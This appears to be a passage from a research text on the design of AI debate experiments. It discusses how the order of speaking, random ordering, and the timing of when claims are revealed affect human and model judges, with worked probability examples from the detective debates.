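When both debaters write simultaneously, the experimenter can swap the order of their arguments without changing the text. If B's argument replies to A's from the same round, putting B first means the judge reads a reply to something they haven't seen. In a sequential debate, the experimenter can only start again with B opening, which produces a new text. Any difference in the verdict could come from the new wording instead of the order.

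In their 2026 experiment on human and model judges, Carro and colleagues avoided sequential debates because their earlier results suggested that the format favors the second speaker. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, and the researchers prepared each of the 100 debates in both orders, for 200 transcripts. A model can judge both versions without remembering the first, but a person can't, so an experimenter needs a different person for each version.

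An option that takes fewer resources is to change the order between rounds, so that the judge reads A then B in one round and B then A in the next. In the same 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues did this with panels of model judges that discussed a debate. They reversed the order of the panel members' statements in the second round, which gave every member the same average position. But equal average positions don't guarantee equal influence. In the sequence A, B, B, A, side A comes first and last, which gives it an advantage if judges remember beginnings and endings best.

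Judging in both orders is most useful when the experimenter reports how often the verdict changes, because averages alone can hide a judge who ignores the arguments. Gemma-3-4b, a small open model in the 2026 experiment, was right on 72.3% of questions before reading a debate and 47.5% afterward. A judge who always sides with the opening speaker would score exactly 50% across both orders, and a judge who flips a coin would also average 50%. Swapping the order would change all of the first judge's verdicts but only half of the second's.

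Shuffling the speaking order works well for comparing debaters because each debater gets its share of good and bad positions. In the 2025 experiment, the models took turns opening the sequential debates. The two most persuasive models kept their ranks in simultaneous debates, although the bottom two swapped.

### What a random order does to one verdict

Suppose that speaking order explains the whole difference between 63% and 41% in the detective debates. If software picks the order at random, judges will be right in (63 + 41) / 2 = 52% of debates, so the honest debater will win slightly more often than it loses. This is better for training than always letting the dishonest debater speak first, because the honest debater would then win only 41% of the time and training would reward dishonesty.

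The advantage is small, however. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% would take about 2,400 verdicts, enough to measure the rate to within 2 points. Training can average over that many debates, but someone deciding a single question can't.

If two independent judges read the same debate in opposite orders, and all debates are equally difficult, both judges are right in 0.63 × 0.41 = 26% of debates and both are wrong in 0.37 × 0.59 = 22%. They disagree in the remaining 52%.

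Opposite orders account for only about 5 percentage points of this disagreement. Two judges who read the debate in the same order would still disagree about 47.5% of the time, because each is so often wrong. To measure the effect of order from disagreements, an experimenter therefore needs some pairs of judges who read the debate in the same order.

Keeping only the verdicts on which both judges agree would hardly help here, because the judges are close to guessing and their shared verdicts would be right 54% of the time. The procedure helps much more with better judges. If judges were right 90% of the time in one order and 80% in the other, two judges reading in opposite orders would disagree on 26% of debates, and their shared verdicts would be right 97% of the time. With capable judges, reading a debate in both orders can therefore identify doubtful cases.

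### When the claims come before all the evidence

Randomizing which debater speaks first does not change when judges learn which answer each debater defends. Suppose a debate about the supply ship opens with a screen showing which debater argues for A and which for B. One judge then reads A's case first and another reads B's case first, but both already know which answer the line about the forty crates is meant to support. If knowing this makes the line seem stronger, it can do so in either order.

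Consultancy has only one speaker, so there is no speaking order to randomize. An experimenter can randomly assign the side the consultant defends, as in assigned consultancy. A judge who overrates whatever the consultant claims will then overrate A in some sessions and B in others, so neither answer gains an advantage across many sessions, but the consultant still does.

Randomizing when the judge learns the claim addresses this problem more directly, but it doesn't cancel errors the way randomizing who speaks first can. If reading a case first adds 11 points to its chances, A gains 11 points when its case comes first and loses 11 when it comes second, so randomizing the speaking order cancels the errors on average. An early claim, however, pushes judges toward the claimed answer, and a late claim at best adds no error. In the earlier example of an open consultant, the judge who misread the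 contrary line after seeing the claim ended at 60% for A, when 43% was correct. If half the judges saw the claim early and made this mistake, and half saw it late and did not, their average would be 51.5%, so randomizing would remove only half of the error.

Randomizing when judges see the claim is mainly useful for measuring overrating, the gap between the probabilities given by judges who see it early and those who see it late. If individual probabilities typically vary by 30 points, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 140 judges in each group, with one session each.

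The detective debates would suit such a test with little change. Each side's opening already presents facts without accusing anyone, so the software could name the accused suspects before the openings for half of the judges and after them for the other half. Randomizing the speaking order separately would create four groups:

| | Accusations named before the openings | Accusations named after the openings |
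|---|---|---|
| Culprit's accuser speaks first | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Culprit's accuser speaks second | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing columns would show the effect of disclosure, and comparing rows the effect of speaking order. Every story would have to appear in all four groups, so that order isn't confused with difficulty again. Because each side picks facts that suit its case, some judges would guess the accusations from the openings, and their guesses would make the effect of disclosure look smaller than it is.

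Asking judges for a probability partway through could also change the result. According to the belief-adjustment model, judges who state a belief after each step give extra weight to whatever comes last, which in an evidence-first session is the claim. Suppose a judge starts at 50% for A, reads quotes with combined strength −0.2, and learns of a claim for A with strength 0.5. If the claim comes last, the judge falls to 40% after the quotes and rises to 70% after the claim. If the claim comes first, the judge rises to 75% and falls to 60%. On this account, delaying the claim would increase its influence, the opposite of what the anchoring experiment by Wu and colleagues found for numbers. An experimenter could test for this effect by asking only a random half of the judges for the intermediate probability.
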